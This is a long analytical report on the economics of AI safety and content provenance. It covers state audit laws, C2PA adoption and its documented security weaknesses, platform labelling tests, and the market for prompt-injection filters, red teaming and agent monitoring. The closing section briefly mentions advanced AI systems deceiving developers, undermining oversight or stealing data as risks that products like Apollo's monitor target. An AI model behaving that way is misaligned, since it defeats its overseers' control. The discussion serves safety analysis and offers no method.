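| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
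| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessments by independent verification organisations | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | State register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency | Signed in September 2026 |
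| California SB 1119 | Independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots | Signed in September 2026 |

The reporting laws create little direct demand for outside auditors. A developer can write a safety framework with its own staff and lawyers, and it probably already employs the people it needs to investigate an incident within 72 hours.

Illinois will create demand for audits, but from very few customers. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year, the total would be $10 million, about 0.4% of what Gartner expects the world to spend on securing AI in 2026. Those contracts could still help auditors win voluntary work from other companies, because a firm that has examined a leading developer's models gains experience and a well-known client.

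SB 813 relies on developers choosing to be assessed. An earlier version offered them protection from some lawsuits in return, but *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, mentions no such protection in its summary of the final law. Without that protection, developers have much less reason to volunteer. The senator's office calls the law the first of its kind in the country, but WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

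SB 1119 may create more business for auditors than SB 813, although it covers only companion chatbots. Its audits are compulsory, and operators face lawsuits from children harmed by a violation, or their parents, as well as enforcement by state officials. Child-safety audits are a different service from security audits, but an auditor who tests how a chatbot responds to a manipulative user could offer both.

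MLex (2026) expects California's two laws on assessors to prepare the way for further audit requirements. Passing these laws first makes sense, because a state that required audits without them would have to accept whatever auditors were available. But it also gives AI developers another reason to wait, since an assessment they buy in 2027 may not meet the standards of a later mandate.

### Real demand or paperwork

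A mandate can easily get a company to buy an audit report, but getting the company to pay for a good one is much harder. Suppose a law requires a yearly security audit and fines companies $500,000 for not complying. Inspectors check one company in five, and they always notice a missing audit but recognise a superficial one only 10% of the time.

| The company's choice | Price of the audit | Expected fine | Total |
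|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Superficial audit | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Thorough audit | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |

The law gives the company a strong reason to buy an audit, and the superficial one is by far the cheapest choice. It would still be the cheapest if the fine doubled, at a total cost of $35,000. Inspectors would have to recognise more than three quarters of superficial audits before the thorough one became cheaper. Otherwise, the company will buy the thorough audit only if it expects that audit to prevent at least $65,000 more of its own losses than the superficial one would.

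New York's inspectors only had to compare published documents with a list of legal requirements, and they missed at least 16 of the 17 potential problems. Judging whether a red team tried hard enough takes far more skill, so Illinois's audits could become a formality unless someone inspects the auditors' work.

Marking laws are easier to enforce. An inspector, a journalist or a competitor can generate an image, run it through the provider's free tool and see within minutes whether the mark is there. A provider that ignores the duty is likely to be caught, so it has to buy or build a mark that at least passes this check. It is harder to test whether the mark survives cropping, compression or a deliberate attempt to remove it. Unless regulators pay for such tests, providers may choose marks that pass the quick check but disappear when someone takes a screenshot.

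## Why do provenance tools spread slowly even among their supporters?

Companies that support provenance tools still make little use of them, because each company's benefit depends on what others do. A camera maker gains little from signing photographs if publishers discard the provenance records, and a publisher gains little from keeping the records if no platform shows them to readers. The technology also has known weaknesses, which give cautious companies another reason to wait.

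In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that could sign its photographs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Sony and Canon have since added signing to some of their professional models. But PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reports that when a reporter asked every camera manufacturer in 2025 why the rollout was so slow, many said they were waiting for news publications to adopt the system. It also reports that the publications were waiting for more cameras to support it. Platforms have a similar excuse, since few of the photographs they receive carry a provenance record and few readers ask to see one.

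### Why it can pay to wait

Suppose signing costs a newspaper $50,000 a year and would bring in $200,000 a year if every platform displayed the record. If the platforms that display it reach a share *s* of the newspaper's audience, the newspaper's yearly gain from signing is

$200,000 × *s* − $50,000,

which is positive only when *s* is above 25%.

Platforms have a threshold too. Suppose a platform spends $2 million a year to read and display records, and would earn $5 million a year from this if every publisher signed. If revenue rises in proportion to the share of publishers who sign, the platform gains only when more than 40% do.

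| Audience reached by platforms that display records | Publishers that sign | Newspaper's gain from signing | Platform's gain from displaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −$50,000 | −$2 million |
| 20% | 20% | −$10,000 | −$1 million |
| 50% | 50% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 100% | 100% | $150,000 | $3 million |

When nobody has adopted the system, whoever goes first loses money. A few enthusiasts could raise both shares to 20%, but they would still lose money, and some would eventually drop out. Near-zero adoption is therefore stable. Near-universal adoption is also stable, because a newspaper that stopped signing would give up $150,000 a year, and the others would still gain if a few left. Everyone prefers near-universal adoption, but no single company can bring it about.

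Real publishers differ more than this. A broadcaster that forgers often impersonate may benefit enough from signing to start before any platform displays the record. If there are many such broadcasters, they could push the platforms over their threshold.

A publisher's decision to sign also depends on whether it expects platforms to display the records. A newspaper that sees a 50% chance that all platforms will soon display them, and a 50% chance that none will, expects to gain $50,000 a year by signing. If it changes those estimates to 20% and 80%, it expects to lose $10,000 a year. A platform that promises to display records and then doesn't therefore makes publishers less likely to sign.

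Some benefits of provenance tools arrive only when almost everyone uses them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people can simply remove a provenance record, and that the only way to deter them is to treat a missing record as suspicious. This makes sense only if nearly all content carries one. Suppose one in ten photographs sent to a picture desk is fake, and the fakes never carry a record. If 1% of genuine photographs carry one, a photograph without a record has a 10.1% chance of being fake, barely more than the 10% chance for any photograph. If half of genuine photographs carry one, the chance is 18%, and if 99% do, it is 92%. Early adopters pay for signing for years before they get this benefit.

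Samsung has made that outcome harder to reach. Its Galaxy S25 phones add a C2PA record only to photographs edited with AI. PetaPixel calls this backwards because proving that a photograph is real is much easier than proving that it is fake.

### How many news images carry a record

News publishers' images still almost never carry C2PA provenance records. In July 2026, IPTC's monthly Metawatch survey found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22% (IPTC, *C2PA content credentials*, 2026). The survey uses software to check the lead images of up to 20 recent articles from each publisher on a curated list of major news publishers around the world (IPTC, *About Metawatch*, 2026).

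Four of the 15 signed images were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, though a signed photograph later edited in Adobe's software would probably count under Adobe. Thirteen records passed validation. One had an expired certificate, and another image had changed after signing, which usually happens when a website's delivery software compresses it.

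The share of images with a record has since risen to 0.54% in the November run, which covered 7,350 images from 477 publishers, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). That is about 40 images, which could all have come from two publishers signing every lead image, so it is too early to call the rise a trend.

The survey can't show whether a publisher removed a record or never had one, but ordinary photo metadata offers a clue. Only 9.9% of the images in the November run contained any of IPTC's standard fields, such as the caption or the photographer's name, and 377 of the 477 publishers had none. Their publishing systems probably discard any metadata in the file. This problem is older than C2PA, as the company IMATAG found no embedded metadata in 80% of editorial images in 2018. In September 2026, IPTC found none in 89%.

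Part of the delay is within publishers' own control. A publisher can stop its own software from deleting metadata without waiting for others, and some have. IMATAG found credits in none of USA Today's images in 2019, while IPTC now finds them in 95% of the newspaper's lead images. But between June and September 2026, 18 publishers lost all their metadata, while 9 began to include some.

The survey covers only news websites, so it misses most of the files that phones and AI tools sign. The publication Indicator reports that technology companies have already put machine-readable tags on billions of pieces of AI-generated content. Files are much more likely to carry a signature when they are created than when a reader sees them.

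### What platforms do with the records

In September 2024, Adobe (2024) reported that TikTok and Meta had committed to using Content Credentials to label AI-generated content, and that Google was exploring how to tell YouTube viewers that a camera had captured a video.

A year later, platforms did poorly in two tests. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes uploading a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried a signed provenance record. All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. In an audit published that autumn, Indicator uploaded 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos to five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 of them (33%).

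Platforms have improved since then. Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | AI files labelled, March (Indicator) | AI files labelled, September (Rijsbosch and colleagues) | What happens to the C2PA record |
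|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Shows details behind an icon but removes the record from the image |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Removed in the Post's 2025 test |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% | Mostly removed; some downloads had one |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% | Removes the original; adds a record of its own label |
| Instagram | 14% | 82% | Mostly removed |
| X | Not tested | 41% | Mostly removed |

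Instagram's improvement looks real, although each platform's September figure is based on at most 17 uploads and the two audits used different tools. In March, Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and in September it labelled all five files from the same three companies.

Mismatched formats explain many of the failures in March. Meta's AI tool marked its images with an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA records. IPTC (2026) worked out from Indicator's results that Instagram read the ordinary field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex records. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA and "simply need the will to prioritize it."

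Labels are much rarer on files that have lost their marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for posts about subjects such as floods, wars and elections. In a sample of 400 of these posts, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label.

All of these tests used AI-generated content, so they don't show what happens to a newspaper's signed photograph. A platform can label every AI-generated image and still not tell readers who took a genuine one. LinkedIn displays records for both kinds of image, and YouTube can indicate that a camera captured a video. But Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA records but sometimes use them internally without showing them to users. The newspaper then gets almost no benefit from signing its photographs, although the platform gets much of it.

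### What a publisher gains from a label

The best evidence that labels help publishers comes from an experiment reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, May 2026). Norway's Project Reynir, which promotes C2PA in newsrooms, commissioned the experiment. In late 2024 the researchers showed previews of news articles to 6,114 adults, about 2,000 each in Norway, the UK and the United States. Each person saw three articles from a widely trusted source in their own country, such as BBC News, and three from a less trusted one, such as The Sun.

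The images had either no label or one of three kinds of label. The simplest was a Content Credentials logo. The second added details such as the source, date and place, and the third also described how the publisher had verified and edited the image. Participants then rated their trust in the source from 1 to 7.

| Label | Trust in the source | Credibility of its images | Transparency of the images |
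|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

These are differences from the group that saw no label, whose average trust was 3.91. The fullest label's effect was nearly half as large as the 1.05-point gap between the trusted and less trusted sources. Less trusted sources gained slightly more than trusted ones. In the United States, the logo alone made no difference.

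A real newspaper should expect a smaller gain in trust than the experiment found, because the experiment put the details under the image, whereas most newspaper readers would have to notice an icon and click on it. Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025) reports a test with 2,032 people in which 60% didn't notice the icon and only 28% correctly identified it. If 28% of readers spot the icon, half of those open the details, and each reader who opens them gains 0.50 points of trust, the average gain across all readers is 0.07 points.

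Of the readers who did see the details, 72% found them useful for judging whether an image was authentic. But neither study measured whether anyone bought a subscription. The $200,000 benefit in the example could be far too high, and if the true benefit were below $50,000, signing wouldn't pay even if every platform took part.

### Why sellers of AI-made content avoid labels

People who publish AI-generated content have a reason not to mark it. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) studied TikTok before and after it required creators to disclose such content, and ran experiments. Their data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that disclosure reduced likes by 7% to 8%. According to the published version of the study, the experiments suggested that viewers felt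 less personal connection to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort.

Two smaller experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, also found that people engaged less with Instagram content labelled as AI-made (*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*). The effect was strongest for emotional posts, according to Sørensen of Copenhagen Business School.

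Other studies found little or no change in engagement. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which labels didn't significantly change how much people said they would engage. It also cites 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. The TikTok result deserves more weight on engagement because it reflects what people did on a real platform, though other things on the platform may have changed at the same time.

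Even a small penalty can matter when removing a provenance record takes no effort. If a creator's income of $100,000 a year rises and falls with likes, a 7.5% drop in likes costs $7,500, and the creator can avoid that loss by taking a screenshot, which removes the record. Platforms that sell advertising also lose revenue if people engage less. Hiding the use of AI would stop working if nearly every genuine image carried a record, because the missing record would give it away, but at today's level of adoption nobody will notice that it's missing.

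A more detailed disclosure can raise or lower trust, depending on what it reveals. In a study of 40 people, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a detailed account of how a newsroom had used AI reduced trust and subscriptions, while a one-line disclosure didn't reduce trust. In the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, which used no AI-generated images, the most detailed label raised trust the most. A newspaper that uses AI for some of its illustrations could therefore gain trust by adding detailed labels to its photographs, but lose trust if it labels the AI illustrations the same way.

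Honest photographers may also avoid provenance records if readers come to associate them with AI. Creators who don't use AI already call a mistaken AI label a "scarlet letter", according to YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026). Norwegian newsrooms want their own icon, partly so that their work stands out from other content that carries the standard "cr" icon. Only 3% of people in the Norwegian test preferred the standard icon.

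### Technical reasons to hesitate

A publisher can also reasonably doubt whether the records are secure enough. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) summarise what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Their team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, used formal methods. These describe a system and its attacker mathematically and check whether the attacker can defeat a stated security goal.

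C2PA states two such goals. Checking software should notice if someone has tampered with the record, and it should notice changes to the protected parts of the file. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard achieve neither. The versions also miss three goals that the researchers consider essential: reliable timestamps, agreement between different checking tools, and protection of the whole file. They give several examples:

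- **A revoked key.** Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature, while another approved tool rejected it. C2PA makes checks for revoked certificates optional, out of concern for users' privacy.
- **A replaced date.** The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. Someone can remove it and attach another one without detection, which could make an old photograph of a flood look recent.
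- **A false location.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, so that people can remove it later. The researchers changed the location, and an approved tool displayed the false one.
- **An expired record.** An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. American law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

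These flaws don't let anyone forge records at will. The underlying cryptography is well tested, and Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea. But they advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, which are among the uses customers would be most willing to pay for. They also found that approval of C2PA products depends largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code.

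A publisher that expects a safer version next year may also wait, so that it changes its systems only once. Version 2.3, from January 2026, adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

In their Microsoft report early in 2026, Young and colleagues proposed a partial remedy of combining signed records with watermarks that lead back to a stored copy. The September upload test supports this, because Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise files after the platforms had removed most other marks. Readers can also compare the watermark with the record, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats a conflict between them as a concrete reason to investigate.

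Watermarks make it less important for platforms to preserve records, but someone still has to look up the stored copy and show it to readers. Watermarks also add costs, since their databases can be expensive to maintain, as IPTC notes. Suppose a watermark raises the newspaper's costs from $50,000 to $80,000 a year. To break even, the newspaper then needs 40% of its audience to be able to see the record, up from 25%. The watermark is worth buying if it raises that share from 20% to 45%, because a yearly loss of $10,000 becomes a gain of $10,000.

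Young and colleagues also argue that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing software. They want camera makers to build in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that keeps the signing key out of reach, but makers can't add one to cameras they have already sold. They also suggest that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results. This would prevent many mistakes, but photographers who bought older cameras would get even less visible benefit from them.

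### The supporters' reply

IPTC says people should be able to remove C2PA records, because many tools have legitimate reasons to delete metadata and forcing them to keep it could harm compatibility and limit users' control. In response to security concerns, it says that C2PA uses the same kind of cryptography as online banking and that recent versions have fixed early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. It adds that American and allied government agencies have reviewed the technology.

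This only partly answers the criticism. Golaszewski and colleagues object to how C2PA uses cryptography, not to the cryptography itself, and requiring a timestamp doesn't by itself stop someone from replacing it. The allied agencies' guidance that IPTC cites dates from January 2025, more than a year before the analysis.

IPTC is more persuasive on cost. A certificate for a publisher's identity costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, and most of the expense comes from fitting signing into the newsroom's systems. Those systems must sign every size of each image and stop deleting the records afterwards. If the certificate accounts for $2,000 of the example newspaper's $50,000 annual cost, making it free would lower the share of the audience the newspaper needs to reach only from 25% to 24%. Publishing software with signing built in could help far more. If it cut the total cost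 to $10,000 a year, the newspaper would need to reach only 5% of its audience.

Software with built-in support for content provenance is starting to appear. In July 2026 IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for the method it recommends to publishers. In October it reported from a summit in Tokyo that vendors had shown their tools were ready, and that a Japanese broadcaster had been using C2PA in production for a year (IPTC (2026)). France Télévisions already signs its daily news broadcasts.

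The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded in 2019 to promote the technology, defends the slow pace in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. It argues that open standards require compromise among many industries and take longer than an ordinary product, but that no other approach will last. It points to its more than 6,000 members, a programme for approving products, and Google's Pixel 10, which made signing available to millions of people.

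The example supports part of this argument. A company could develop its own format much faster, but if rival platforms refused to display it and it reached only 20% of the newspaper's audience, signing would never be worthwhile. A shared standard can reach everyone. But a large membership doesn't mean that members use the standard. Several platforms that removed the record in the Post's test belonged to companies on C2PA's steering committee. The Pixel is better evidence of progress than membership is, because its photographs can carry records even if the phone's owner has never heard of C2PA.

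Norwegian newsrooms are trying to adopt C2PA together through Project Reynir, which aims to bring it to 80% of the country's media industry. If 80% of all publishers signed their content, the platform in the example would gain $2 million a year by displaying provenance records. Norway is too small to have that effect on a global platform, but California's upcoming requirements for platforms may do more.

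Under the Norwegian plan, publishers also display the details on their own websites. If the newspaper reaches 40% of its audience there, and those readers value the record as much as others do, it gains $30,000 a year without help from any platform. The evidence on whether they value it as much is mixed. According to Media Cluster Norway, a BBC study found that provenance details significantly raised trust among people who didn't use the BBC. But Trattner and colleagues found that labels improved regular users' opinion of a source's images slightly more than other people's.

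## Which safety tools reach the market under these conditions?

Most safety tools that sell protect the buyer itself from losses, show results quickly, fit an existing budget and connect to systems the buyer already runs. Filters against prompt injection and software that controls employees' use of AI meet all four conditions, and companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such products. Alignment methods, which aim to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, meet almost none of these conditions. Hardly anyone sells them, and most of the people who benefit will never pay for them.

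### Four conditions for a sale

Suppose the bank is considering a filter and an independent monitoring service, each for $30,000 a year. The filter blocks attacks on the chatbot, and the security chief can see how many it stopped on its first day. The ordinary security budget covers it, and it connects to the chatbot's existing traffic. The monitoring service reads a sample of conversations and reports when the chatbot gives customers harmful financial advice. Customers benefit most from this service, but the first useful report may take months, no department has budgeted for it, and the lawyers have to agree to let an outsider read the transcripts. The bank will probably buy the filter even if the monitoring service would prevent more harm.

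Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour, have a different problem. Suppose such a tool costs $2 million a year and would prevent $10 million of losses, spread evenly over 1,000 companies that use the same model. Each company gains $10,000, so none will buy the tool alone, and most couldn't use it anyway because they can't access the model's internals. The model's provider could buy it and charge each customer an extra $3,000. But customers would have to believe that the tool made the model safer, which is as hard to check as the quality of an audit.

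The table applies the argument to eight kinds of tool. "At scale" means sales of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

| Tool | Who pays | Who benefits | Sold at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection filters | Deployers | Deployers; customers whose data could leak | Yes, often as part of a larger product |
| Control of employees' AI use | Employers | Employers; clients whose data employees might paste into a chatbot | Yes |
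| Governance software | Deployers, often for legal compliance | Deployers; people the rules protect, if the software changes what deployers do | Yes |
| Red teaming | AI developers; some deployers | The buyer; other users of the same model | Partly; free tools and platform features do much of the work |
| Monitoring after deployment | Deployers | Deployers; customers and others whom the system affects | Yes as security software, rarely as an independent service |
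| Interpretability tools | AI developers, investors, donors | Everyone who relies on the model | No, though a few start-ups sell them |
| Alignment methods | AI developers, governments, donors | Users and the public | No; developers do most of the work themselves |
| Content detectors | Platforms, newsrooms; AI providers where the law requires free tools | Readers; people whom fakes depict | No sign of it so far |

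### Spending by type of product

One could easily fit an argument like this to whatever sells, so it should be tested against spending data. Gartner divides its forecast for securing AI into four named segments and a remainder.

| Segment | 2026, $ million | 2027, $ million | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
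| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |

The four named segments fit the argument fairly well. On the day it buys usage control, a company can stop employees from pasting client data into a public chatbot, and a gateway handles traffic that the company already sends to AI models. None of the four segments covers tools that make the underlying model safer.

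However, the table is inconclusive, because Gartner doesn't say what "other" contains. Application security probably includes both filters and testing tools, so there is no separate figure for red teaming. The growth rates are also too similar to show buyers moving from one kind of product to another.

Governance platforms look like an exception because they don't block attacks. They keep a list of AI systems and collect evidence for regulators, and they sell because they quickly give the buyer paperwork that somebody has asked for. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) attributes the demand to the spread of AI laws. It also reports a 2025 survey of 360 organisations in which those with such a platform were 3.4 times as likely to govern AI very effectively. The survey doesn't show that the software caused the difference, since companies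 that already take governance seriously are more likely to buy it.

In that February publication, Gartner put 2026 spending on governance platforms at $492 million. By August its figure for the same year was $275 million. The drop means that a segment figure can be wrong by almost half, but it isn't good evidence that the postponement of European rules hurt sales, because Gartner may have narrowed the definition.

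Buyers' stated priorities match the spending. McKinsey's *The cybersecurity provider's next opportunity* draws on a survey of more than 200 cyber security leaders. These leaders ranked observability (software that records what a system is doing) and governance as their top needs for securing AI, followed by scanning for sensitive data, monitoring for vulnerabilities and scanning code. All of these deal with the company's own systems and data. Like BCG, McKinsey found that buyers prefer existing vendors, though they would look elsewhere if those vendors fell short.

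### Why few clients ask for monitoring after deployment

According to Pratt, AI assurance firms told Partnership on AI that they do most of their work before a system goes live, and that clients request monitoring afterwards less than any other service. Partnership on AI considers monitoring a basic part of any credible assurance.

A test before launch has a deadline. The security chief can refuse to approve a chatbot until someone has tested it, and the project's budget can cover the cost. After launch, nobody is waiting for a report, the project team has moved on, and a bad finding means taking down a service that customers already use.

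A test before launch can't find weaknesses introduced later. Suppose the bank's chatbot has a 10% chance of a serious weakness at launch, and a 1% chance each month of acquiring a new one because someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Over two years, the chance of at least one new weakness is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, which is about twice the chance at launch.

Yet vendors do sell monitoring software, some of it at high prices. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Nikesh Arora told investors that one leading AI developer was paying the security company more than $200 million a year for observability software, which monitors the computer clusters where the developer trains and runs its models. Arora expected Prisma AIRS, the company's platform for securing AI, to reach $100 million a year from all its customers combined within a couple of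 quarters.

Safety tools seem more likely to reach the market when they detect losses that the buyer bears. A developer whose training cluster fails loses money within minutes, so it has a financial reason to detect the failure immediately. An outside assurer who monitors a chatbot for unfair or harmful answers mainly finds losses borne by people other than the deployer, and those findings could be used against the deployer in court.

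Pratt's finding comes from what assurers said around a workshop, and nobody counted requests. Companies that monitor their AI with their own staff or a security vendor's software would have no reason to ask an assurer, so the finding is weak evidence of how much monitoring companies do. It is better evidence that few pay an independent firm for it.

### What happens to start-ups after a larger company buys them

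Many specialised tools reach customers only after a larger company buys the start-up that made them. Gartner sees many start-ups in application security and usage control, and expects big security companies to buy them. Such deals are still only a small share of the total. SecurityWeek counted 426 cyber security mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

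The best-documented case is Protect AI, whose products scanned model files and red-teamed AI systems. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced in April 2025 that it would buy the start-up, but didn't disclose the price. GeekWire put it at about $500 million, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025). The deal closed that summer. SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* describes the plan to make the technology and the team a central part of Prisma AIRS.

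The integration was complete by October, six months after the first announcement. Palo Alto Networks then launched a version of its Prisma AIRS platform that kept the tools as modules. Its three main parts were live protection for AI agents, model scanning, and automated red teaming with more than 500 specialised attacks.

By June 2026 Prisma AIRS had more than 300 customers, three times as many as a quarter earlier. Its largest sale, worth over $20 million, was to a consulting firm that already used Palo Alto Networks' platform and had worked with the company for several months on securing AI. A small specialist would have struggled to win that contract. But 300 is less than half a percent of Palo Alto Networks' more than 70,000 customers, and $100 million a year would be only about 1% of the recurring revenue from its newer security products. The figures also cover all of Prisma AIRS, so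 they don't show how many customers use its red teaming.

Arora told investors that finding weaknesses was "a critical first step" but that real protection came from blocking attacks as they happen, which suggests that the blocking module matters most to Palo Alto Networks. The company has kept adding products of that kind. It bought Koi, which protects employees' computers from risky AI tools, for a reported $400 million, according to SecurityWeek. It has also completed its purchase of Portkey, an AI gateway that handles trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) each month.

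Promptfoo makes a free, open-source tool for red teaming language models and a paid product for companies. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the start-up and build its tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents. By then, more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 were using Promptfoo's tools. That share makes red teaming look much more widespread than sales figures would, since many of those companies may have used only the free version.

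Promptfoo says that access to the model will help teams catch weaknesses earlier, and that it will keep maintaining the open-source tool. Tests built into Frontier should reach companies that would never have looked for a red-teaming vendor. But a bank that wants to compare an OpenAI model with a rival's would now be using a test that OpenAI owns. The open code reduces this problem because anyone can read the tests and add new ones, but the bank can't learn from it which attacks OpenAI chose not to develop.

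Gartner warns that although a larger owner can give a start-up financial stability and more features, consolidation may slow innovation and leave customers with products that no longer meet their particular needs. The bank's need to test for false mortgage promises is one example.

### Do commercial tools also reduce larger risks?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether selling tools helps with dangers that no customer is paying to prevent, such as an advanced AI system that deceives its developers. Apollo Research, which tests leading models for deception, bet in January 2026 that it does. It changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. It says it could not have met growing demand as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). Its first product monitors AI agents that write software.

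Its chief executive explains the reasoning in *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026). He expects AI systems that can automate AI research to be larger versions of today's systems. If so, a company that learns to monitor today's coding agents will know much of what it needs to monitor more dangerous ones. Some products also address both kinds of risk directly. For example, access controls that stop a malicious employee from stealing data could stop a misaligned AI system from doing the same.

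Hobbhahn's case is also financial. He estimates that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and thinks investors would provide this money faster than donors. Donor funding can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months when it collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit* (2026). Luthien, a smaller safety organisation, also became a public benefit corporation, partly because grants came too slowly and partly because the start-up programme it had joined accepts only for-profit companies.

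Hobbhahn acknowledges that his argument depends largely on how well lessons from today's products carry over to future systems, and that it should not convince anyone who thinks safety mainly needs new theory. He doesn't think theoretical work or most governance work can support a company. He thinks monitoring is the most promising product because he expects it to carry over well and have many buyers, but he wrote that nobody had yet verified this in practice. Two months later, few clients were asking assurance firms for monitoring, though Apollo is selling software, which companies buy more readily.

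*AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026), an essay from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, concedes that markets price safety terribly but argues that revenue is a useful check on whether a product meets a real need. Researchers who live on grants can work for years on the wrong problem without finding out. Mawby, who is building a safety company, and Landes also argue that governments can require a safety measure more easily once companies can buy it.

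Their second argument is stronger than their first. Revenue shows whether the buyer wants a product, which is a poor guide to its value when the buyer bears little of the harm. The bank would turn down the earlier $40,000 audit because it saves the bank only $25,000, even though it saves customers another $75,000. The auditor would earn nothing from a service worth far more than its price. A company that took the lack of sales as a sign that it was working on the wrong problem would drop the service.

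People outside a company can have little influence over its safety measures, as the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok shows. *Why AI safety should be for profit* reports that Grok produced about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days around the end of 2025. Many of the people depicted had not consented, and they had no contract with xAI that would let them demand a filter. The company added technical restrictions after California's attorney general opened an investigation. The essay rightly presents this as evidence that financial and legal pressure makes companies act, but the pressure came from a public official after the harm, and no safety vendor could have relied on it for sales beforehand.

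Critics also worry that selling safety tools can pull an organisation away from safety work. The same essay quotes Kat Woods, who has founded several charities, as saying that for-profit companies "massively distort your incentives" because customers want to improve their own lives, not the world. Hobbhahn shares some of this concern. He writes that an organisation might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that the developers will pay more for capability tests or training environments. Each step can seem justified because the extra revenue could fund safety work later, and he admits he worries about reasoning this way himself.

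Apollo has tried to guard against this. It reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations, and gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. For now, the other two directors can outvote Kokotajlo unless the company's rules give him a veto. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards, and donors still pay for some of its research and governance work.

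The stated aims of Watcher, Apollo Research's monitoring product, haven't changed so far. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* describes Watcher as one of the few security products that also look for deception and attempts to undermine human oversight. But this source is a job advertisement, and Apollo has sold Watcher for less than a year, which is too short to show whether the company will keep paying for features that customers don't ask for.

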